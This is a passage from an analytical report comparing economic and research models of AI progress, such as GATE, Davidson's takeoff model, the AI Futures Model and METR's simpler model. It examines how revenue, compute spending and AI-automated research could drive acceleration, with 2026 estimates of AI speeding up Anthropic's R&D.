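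They base this on the value of the work that AI could take over. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI after full automation. If full automation arrived a year sooner, the world would gain something like $50 trillion. If it is ten years away, that gain is worth about $30 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. Spending $25 trillion would therefore be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by ten months.

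The case is weaker if people are much richer by then. If consumption grew 10% a year in the meantime, GATE's planner would value the same $50 trillion at only about $7 trillion today. The spending would then have to bring full automation forward by about three and a half years.

Most of the $25 trillion would also go to adjustment costs. If the planner spent all of it on compute, it would spend 125 times the starting $200 billion but install only about four times as much compute. Each dollar's worth of compute would cost about $460. The planner is willing to pay this much because it is certain that AI will eventually do every task.

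Actual spending on AI chips was at a rate of about $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, around 1% of GATE's figure. The $1 trillion annual rate of AI capex that Epoch AI expected in 2026 is 4% of GATE's figure. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, in line with its recent average. The generative AI industry's annual revenue in June 2026 was less than 0.2% of GATE's starting value for world output. Revenue doesn't capture everything that AI contributes, but growth of 20% a year would require a contribution of about a hundred times that revenue.

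Epoch AI explains that GATE calculates the best investments for the planner and doesn't try to match existing ones, so the first years of a simulation can look very different from reality. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that readers can't tell from the gap alone whether investors or the model's assumptions are wrong. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can cheaply automate physical work, or follow one another. Potlogea and Ho also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and say that the main cause is hard to identify.

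They treat the result as some evidence that investment is too low, to be weighed against the harm that AI could do. Golub emphasizes the harm more strongly, arguing that AI companies don't bear all the harm from risks such as biological weapons and political instability, so slowing AI development might benefit society. GATE's planner doesn't account for this harm.

The loans for Anthropic's chips and data centers support one part of the result, that investment in AI can far exceed sales. But loans of about $50 billion are very weak evidence that the optimal investment is $25 trillion.

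### How much of the growth comes from AI research

The research loop has almost no role in GATE. The model calculates hardware and software progress from research spending, without including the number or ability of AI researchers. AI can speed up research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. Erdil and colleagues say that this approach avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately and becomes more reasonable as research depends less on human labor.

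AI doesn't speed up other research in GATE either. The model holds general productivity constant, so drugs, materials and factory methods never improve. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out one of the effects of AI that economists discuss most and may make their growth estimates too low. If AI raised general productivity, growth would accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner's problem would be much harder to solve.

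These choices rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves extremely fast on a roughly fixed stock of chips. For software to become 100 times as efficient in the first year, research spending would have to rise about 700,000-fold under GATE's formula, from $5 billion to $3.5 quadrillion, or more than 30 times world output. The required spending would rise further as new gains became harder to find. Potlogea and Ho say that software could improve this fast in GATE only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. The simulations therefore provide no evidence about whether such an explosion could happen, because GATE's assumptions exclude it.

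Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model, considers this its main fault. He says that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" that effectively ignore superhuman performance. AI systems that were faster or better than any human researcher might find improvements that no amount of human research could produce. They might also build fabs faster or bypass the existing chip industry. In GATE's most aggressive preset, based on the 95th percentile of its parameters, AI advanced much more slowly than in Greenblatt's median forecast.

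Greenblatt also noticed that GATE has no experiment compute, since the planner can use chips only to train or run models. This could bias the results in either direction. A shortage of chips would slow research more than it does in GATE, but buying more chips would also speed research up, an effect GATE leaves out. Greenblatt does think GATE is better than earlier models at representing how money earned from automation pays for new fabs.

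### Other objections and the replies

Soon after GATE's release, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed it in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and studying the model barely changed their minds. Benzell estimates that about a quarter of work could be done remotely. He argues that even if AI immediately automated all of it, there would be too little time to build the machines needed for the rest.

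GATE treats truck drivers and report writers as equally replaceable by software, given enough compute. But to automate physical work, companies would have to replace much of the world's equipment, and Fradkin points out that they haven't even finished switching to electric cars. Epoch AI conceded at GATE's launch that AI would probably need robots and other equipment for many tasks. Erdil and colleagues say they left out the distinction between mental and physical work because there are no good measurements of it.

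Benzell also objects to using the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. He doubts that anyone could measure how easily one task replaces another, such as trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. Most tasks may be fairly good substitutes, but a few that are hard to replace could hold back the whole economy. He therefore advises users to choose a lower elasticity than an average would suggest. Potlogea and Ho reply that in their simulations, a large acceleration usually still occurs with much stronger bottlenecks.

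Golub is concerned that the elasticity never changes. An AI system that now helps an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee, and he thinks many of GATE's results could depend on such changes. Erdil and colleagues list the fixed elasticity among the model's limitations, along with the absence of new kinds of work to replace those that disappear.

Benzell's strongest criticism concerns the planner. Full automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a very different share of it. Governments also affect saving by running deficits or financing large projects. Before the release, Benzell advised Epoch AI to let users choose the saving rate directly, which would have made the planner assumption easier to see and test. This change would also bring GATE closer to the revenue loop, because users could set investment at a level that real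 companies and lenders might provide.

GATE's planner also avoids duplicated training. Leading AI companies train similar models in parallel, but GATE adds all training compute together as if they shared one model. Benzell would divide the training figures by five to reflect the number of leading companies. Because training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, this correction would delay automation by only about a year.

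Users can't easily produce a cautious forecast by changing the settings. When Benzell entered the largest allowed value for the compute needed to automate everything, 10⁴¹ operations, GATE still projected 10% world economic growth in 2030. Potlogea and Ho reply to such complaints that adding bottlenecks until the results look familiar would be choosing the answer in advance. They note that critics call GATE both too aggressive and too conservative, and conclude that people shouldn't be confident in either direction. But the two groups of critics object to different omissions. Omitting robots makes GATE's projected growth too fast, omitting AI researchers makes it too slow, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

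### The authors' own list of limitations

Erdil and colleagues add several limitations that their critics mention less often. GATE doesn't track training data, although developers may run out of public text, and data about physical work will be expensive to collect. The model uses a single adjustment cost to represent every bottleneck in the supply chain, so it has no separate limits for electricity or chip-making capacity.

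GATE also treats all effective compute as interchangeable, but moving data between chips may severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical operations. Even if software reached its default ceiling and models used as much inference as GATE allows, training a system that could do every task would take about 10³⁰ operations. The default path to full automation may therefore hit a limit GATE leaves out.

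Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to be wrong about the period after full automation. In the model, training has no further value once AI can do every human task, so the planner stops training. In reality, companies might keep training systems to do work that no human can.

The calculations can also fail, because the computer searches for the planner's best choices by improving an initial guess step by step and may settle on a poor solution. About a year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described this method as "clunky" and said that the optional frictions could make simulations especially unstable. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

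Epoch AI planned to update GATE regularly, but in November 2026 its documentation still described the March 2025 version. That version's starting values predate the rise of coding agents and most of the growth in AI revenue. Users can change many of these values, but they can't add companies, customers or lenders to the model.

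## How other forecasting models treat revenue and investment

GATE calculates how much the world invests in AI, so investment responds to everything else in the model. Most other forecasters take compute growth as a fixed input and calculate only what human or AI researchers achieve with that compute. In their models, compute growth therefore stays the same no matter how much revenue AI generates.

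### Davidson's compute-centric model

An early model of this kind determined investment partly within the model and partly through outside assumptions. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, which could come from better software, better chips and more spending.

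*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions: one for goods and services, one for chip research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labor and AI running on the available compute. As AI takes over tasks, all three outputs rise, and these outputs determine how much capital and compute exist at the next time step. The model takes human labor and general productivity as given.

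In Davidson's model, spending speeds up when investors "wake up" to AI's value, which is assumed to happen once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Human and capital inputs to chip research then grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and the software research workforce grows 25% instead of 20%. World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years. The share of that compute used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and spending on the run can't exceed about 1% of world output.

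Davidson chose these rates by judgment, partly from how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. The extra money could come from AI companies reinvesting revenue or from investors attracted by impressive demonstrations, but he modeled neither in detail. His model does link spending to economic growth, so if automation raises world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

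With Davidson's best-guess values, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about five if AI also automates research and the wider economy.

Judging by sales, investors didn't wait for the 6% threshold that Davidson expected. He estimated that AI would have to add about $0.5 trillion a year to the world economy for each 1% of tasks it automated, so 6% corresponds to $3 trillion, about 17 times the generative AI industry's annual revenue in June 2026. Yet spending on AI chips had been doubling about every 16 months since 2023, more than twice as fast as Davidson assumed for the years after the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because his threshold concerns what AI could automate, which may be far more than employers have used it for. But Anthropic's lenders were acting on revenue forecasts, and Davidson's model doesn't include such expectations.

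Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. With newer data on compute and software, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its model, released in December 2025, simulates research inside one leading AI company. The model first calculates when AI could replace all of the company's programmers, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. It then calculates how quickly AI develops "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally how fast AI improves once it no longer needs human researchers.

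The model therefore covers the research loop in detail. It takes the company's compute and human workforce as inputs, and it leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

The forecasters adjust for these gaps by hand. Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow Automated Coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because automating chip making and the economy could shorten that time. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead capped the time from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Each simulation drew a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. These adjustments allow for the possibility that a money-driven loop matters, but they are guesses about its effect.

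Compute is an input to the model, so higher revenue and investment did not change the amount of compute in the August update's simulations. Anthropic's revenue and Wall Street's forecast of AI capex had both risen sharply since the start of the year, but AI Futures Project had not changed the model's compute and workforce inputs since December. Halstead had come to expect more AI capex since then and mentioned this as a reason to adjust the results.

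### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* rests on two equations:

yearly change in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [log(CS) − log E])

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as many people when f is 50% and 100 times as many when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly labor and compute raise research output, and β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

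In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. In this model, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it.

Kwa uses fixed paths for L and C as inputs. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its yearly growth falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The model's median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, although the same note elsewhere gives mid-2032.

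Most of the early growth in research output comes from growth in compute. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. At those values, growing compute 2.6-fold a year raises research output about 1.9-fold a year, while doubling the number of researchers raises it only about 1.16-fold. So even in a model of the research loop, growth depends on customers and investors continuing to pay for chips, at least until AI can do nearly all of the research.

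### What follows when compute is an input

The table shows which quantities each model calculates ("inside"), which its users supply ("outside"), and which it omits.

| Model | Compute spending | Chip research | Software research by AI | Automation of the wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Partly inside: preset growth rates, plus the effect of world output | Inside | Inside | Inside |
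| *GATE* | Inside, chosen by a planner | Inside, driven by spending | Omitted; software improves with spending | Inside |
| AI Futures Model | Outside | Omitted | Inside | Omitted |
| METR | Outside | Omitted | Inside | Omitted |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Outside, from OpenAI's forecast | Outside, from past price-performance | Omitted | Omitted |

In the last three models, revenue can't speed up progress. In most of METR's simulations, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. An AI company with such systems would presumably earn enormous sums and try to buy far more chips, but the model assumes that compute growth keeps slowing along a preset path. This assumption may turn out to be right, because new fabs take years to build.

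A financing failure doesn't slow compute growth in these models either. If investors stopped funding data centers in 2027, compute in METR's model would still grow 2.6-fold that year. A user can enter a slower path, but has to decide when the failure comes and how large it is. Even then, the model leaves out the feedback in which slower progress reduces revenue and lower revenue reduces compute again.

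The shortcut does less harm over a year or two than over ten. Companies sign data center contracts years ahead, so near-term compute is fairly predictable, and METR's 2.6-fold growth matches the rate Epoch AI measured in November 2026. After 2030, the compute forecast reflects the forecaster's opinion about chip factories, investors and customers.

### Runs with slower compute growth

When the AI Futures Project replaced the model it had used for *AI 2027*, its predicted date for full coding automation moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce accounted for about one year of that delay. The group doesn't separate the effects of compute and workforce.

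Whitfill and colleagues isolate the effect of compute on AI progress. Under the OpenAI spending forecast they use, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. This delays by four years the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks in half of its attempts. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate. It is shorter for the 50% rate because models reach that rate sooner, so more of the progress toward it happens before compute growth slows.

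Whitfill and colleagues' method requires compute to have the same proportional effect at every scale. They checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, so the delays could be even longer.

METR's model, unlike Whitfill and colleagues', includes AI researchers, who could make up for some of the missing chips. Its equations are simple enough to rerun with slower compute growth. In the table below, each parameter is set to the middle of METR's range, and the slowdown in compute and hiring starts at the beginning of 2030. With METR's compute path, these settings give a date close to the published median. In the last column, compute grows at half METR's rate from the start of 2027, which is initially about 1.6-fold a year. World compute growth would slow to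 about the same pace within three years if spending on chips stayed flat while the chips kept improving.

| Share of AI research that AI can do | With METR's compute path | With half the compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | early 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 99% | mid-2032 | about the start of 2038 |

The first milestone comes a little over a year later, and the second more than five years later. Slower compute growth delays automation directly, because effective compute rises more slowly, and indirectly, because researchers run fewer experiments and software improves more slowly. A company that lost its funding would probably hire fewer people too, which would lengthen both delays.

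### Theories of linked feedback loops

Economists have recently modeled research and finance together. Cunningham and colleagues show that when several loops feed the same process, their strengths add up. AI progress accelerates without outside help if a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the loops together.

Suppose existing software contributes 0.5 to this total, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the research loop adds 0.3. The total is 0.8, and growth slows over time. Now suppose better AI also raises output, and the extra output quickly pays for more compute, adding 0.25. The total becomes 1.05 and growth accelerates, which neither loop would have caused without the other.

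Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration alone. Research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that it has risen by about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and find signs that this rate is increasing. Their test holds compute fixed, so it excludes any contribution from the revenue loop.

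In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study how progress in one research sector helps the others and how higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the equations becomes infinite. This result holds even if AI can't yet do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

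In both papers, as in GATE, the money comes from higher output. OpenAI and Anthropic receive only what customers and investors pay them, so the economic loop in these theories is broader than the revenue loop.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to the standard assumption in growth models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Some research steps have to happen in order, and a billion AI researchers may not find a billion useful things to do at once. The article still expects automated research to lead to an explosion in technology, but argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The same limit would reduce how much the revenue loop gains from paying for more AI researchers.

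### Revenue as a forecasting tool

Some forecasters use revenue to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, without modeling what the money buys. The simplest method extends the trend until AI revenue is as large as the world economy. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A similar calculation by You and Bye in August 2026, with threefold growth, gave 2032. They add that on this trend, the leading companies would match the annual growth of today's world economy in less than four years.

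The method assumes that the growth rate will stay steady and that AI, unlike every earlier fast-growing technology industry, won't level off. The AI Futures Project admits there is "something silly" about this, but gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in December 2025 that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. By November 2026, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown a little more than fourfold. Nearly all of that growth came before the autumn, which supports a forecast of slower growth in 2027.

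In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a more elaborate method that relates the leading company's revenue to capability instead of to time. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. They use the capability at that point to set how much effective compute full coding automation requires, and the rest of the model calculates research progress after that.

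If the required revenue is $1 trillion a year, Anthropic's run rate of about $80 billion would have to grow 12.5-fold. This would take about 17 months at sixfold growth a year, which is within the group's 5- to 7-fold range for current growth. If slower data center construction halved the yearly gain in capability, it would take almost three years. The method can therefore show how slower compute growth would delay revenue, which a simple extension of the revenue trend can't, but it leaves out revenue's effect on the supply of compute.

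The $1 trillion threshold is only an example, but any threshold would be a guess, since no company has yet automated all of its coding. The method also assumes that revenue rises exponentially with capability. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. It says it tried to allow for these by choosing a growth rate below Anthropic's past tenfold pace. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4.6-fold a year, was already below the chosen range.

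The group combines this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which it trusts most. All three give similar dates for Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But they all use the same compute path, so their agreement is not evidence that the path is right.

Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to capability. Anthropic's price cuts reduced its revenue growth in 2026, and its usage limits probably did too. A forecaster who saw only the revenue figures could mistake this slower growth for slower progress in AI.

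## Broad automation or AI research: which drives acceleration

Ege Erdil, first author of the *GATE* paper, and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI's largest effects will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They also expect AI to keep improving mainly because companies build more compute, with automated AI research playing a smaller role. Leaders of AI companies tend to emphasize research. Altman, for example, expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

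### Erdil and Barnett's argument

Erdil and Barnett first argue that formal research has contributed little to past growth. US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown about 1.9% a year since 1988. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about the same amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

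Erdil and Barnett's second premise is that the economy pays far more for labor in general than for research. US employers spend about 20 times as much on other work as on research work. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in all labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra equipment doesn't explain, increasing it by 1% would raise output only half as much as the same increase in labor. Other firms also copy many research discoveries, so a company that automates research can't charge for all the benefits. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue from ordinary tasks.

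The third premise concerns AI research. If researchers' effort were the only input, Erdil and Barnett would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software, which suggests experiments matter. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if the same value held for researchers and experiment compute, runaway progress would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

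Finally, Erdil and Barnett argue that research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The other tasks involve laboratory work, equipment, or long projects with other people. An AI system that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so they expect widespread automation before AI takes over research.

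In a "general automation explosion", AI does more kinds of work as compute grows, the economy grows, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. The revenue loop is the part of this process in which AI companies' sales fund more compute.

### Value and speed

The first two premises are about where AI's economic value lies, and they could be true even if automated research drove most of the acceleration in AI. Suppose AI companies earned 95% of their revenue from office work and 5% from research, and the AI systems doing research inside those companies doubled the pace of software progress. Research would then drive the acceleration even though most of the value came from office work. Revenue from office work would also pay for the compute used in research.

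A national average is also a poor guide to a single industry. Research may explain only a fifth of US productivity growth, but Ho and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of recent AI progress to better software. Those software improvements required research, and the research required compute and data.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about speed therefore depends on their other two premises. Automating researchers will speed up AI only a little if they can't make much progress without more experiments. And if AI learns to do research only after most other jobs, revenue from automating those jobs will have transformed the economy before the research feedback loop becomes strong.

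### Objections to the argument

Critics reply that AI research may be one of the easier jobs to automate. Researchers work almost entirely on computers and can often score their results automatically. A failed experiment wastes compute but harms no one, so an AI system can make many mistakes and still be useful if it occasionally has an excellent idea. No law requires a licensed person to do the work. AI researchers are also very highly paid, and their employers have detailed records of their work to train models on.

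Coding agents provide evidence for both sides. Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies to automate ordinary office tasks because that would be more profitable than building narrow research assistants, and programming turned out to be an enormous market. But programming is also a large part of AI research, so coding agents started to automate that research too. Erdil and Barnett's prediction that other jobs would be automated before research has held up better for medical research than for AI research.

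Another objection is that a shortage of researchers limited past research. It takes decades to educate a scientist, few people can do the most difficult work, and nobody can concentrate on it all day. Growth figures since 1988 come from a world with these limits, so they may be of little use for predicting what happens when a company can run a million AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett's third premise would still apply, because those AI researchers would need somewhere to test their ideas.

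Better chips could ease that shortage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, distinguish feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. AI systems that run short of compute for experiments could design more efficient chips, which existing fabs might be able to make, though somebody would still have to pay for them. Erdil and Barnett discuss runaway software progress and automation of the whole economy but don't consider the chip-design loop separately. They expect something close to an explosion that includes chip production, with AI automating the whole supply chain.

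### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace research compute. They describe software progress with the equation

yearly change in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is its research compute, and L is its research labor, whether human or AI. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Each improvement makes the next improvement of the same percentage easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if φ is below 1. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

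Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises with A. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. In the second row, γ is compute's share in producing research effort.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for runaway software progress |
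|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labor can raise research effort only up to a limit. Runaway progress would then require new ideas to keep getting easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could also have started it. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

But the ceiling may be very high. The next table shows how much research effort rises if labor and compute start out equally important and only labor increases.

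| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 3.7× | 5× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 7.5× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no limit |

Most of these elasticities give fairly similar results with 10 times the labor. Research could therefore speed up two- or threefold, and that speedup wouldn't show whether it was about to run out of compute.

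### Why the two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, which is why the estimate of σ is high, at 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in the price of labor relative to compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee.

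The second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's leading models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments the company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Computation became cheaper, but the leading models grew so fast that the cost of one large experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

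Both estimates rest on a weak measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Another weakness of the first estimate is that it may partly reflect companies building larger models for reasons unrelated to the price of labor.

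Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the assumed ratio is far too low. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on the final training of released models. A constant error would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

Neither version is clearly better. The first uses somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its result, which should not have happened if it described research correctly. Its finding that labor can easily replace compute is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling on research effort. But that ceiling would be more than 300 times the original effort, so compute might not be a serious limit for a long time.

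The answer may change as AI systems get better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that companies' ability to predict large-scale results from small experiments stays fixed. If AI improved that ability, each unit of compute would support more useful experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues list other shortages that could slow the research loop: human labor for tasks AI can't do, compute to run the AI researchers, compute to train the next model, and data. In Tadepalli's model, better AI leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do and lets each chip do more research. But the model leaves out experiment compute, so its conditions for an explosion don't settle which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right.

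### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and researchers had moved to the other 74%, the same effort would have produced about 35% more research (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). A much larger effect would have to come from AI helping with work that people still led.

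Programming output rose more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

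Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In a spring survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. People may do more work with AI because each task takes less effort, and some of that work may matter little. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because earlier studies had found that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

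The most important evidence came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

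METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If METR is right, Erdil and Barnett underestimated how soon automated research would speed up AI. The evidence doesn't refute their view of what happens later, since even with an elasticity of 0.7, ten times the labor could more than double the speed of research. AI also could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

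The headline figure for the acceleration is uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', or the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

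Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

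### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Software contributes 0.30 points a year to progress and training compute contributes 0.25, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. If compute keeps contributing 0.25, doubling total progress from 0.55 to 1.10 points a year requires 0.85 from software, about 2.8 times as much as before. This is within Cotra's range of two to three times.

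Researchers are only one source of software progress. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, so with compute fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. Making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive.

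Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times. This is weak support, because earlier reports like this were probably much too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examined a claimed fourfold speedup from Mythos, an earlier Claude model, and his best guess for the real figure was about 1.55. He thought a true fourfold speedup of labor would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is broadly consistent with Cotra's reasoning. Cotra's tenfold figure depends mainly on METR's estimate and the assumed value of σ.

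### Revenue pays for the experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiment compute could have contributed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute. He concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is counted separately.

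Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labor while compute stays fixed, software progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. Doubling research compute while labor stays fixed makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. In that case, labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

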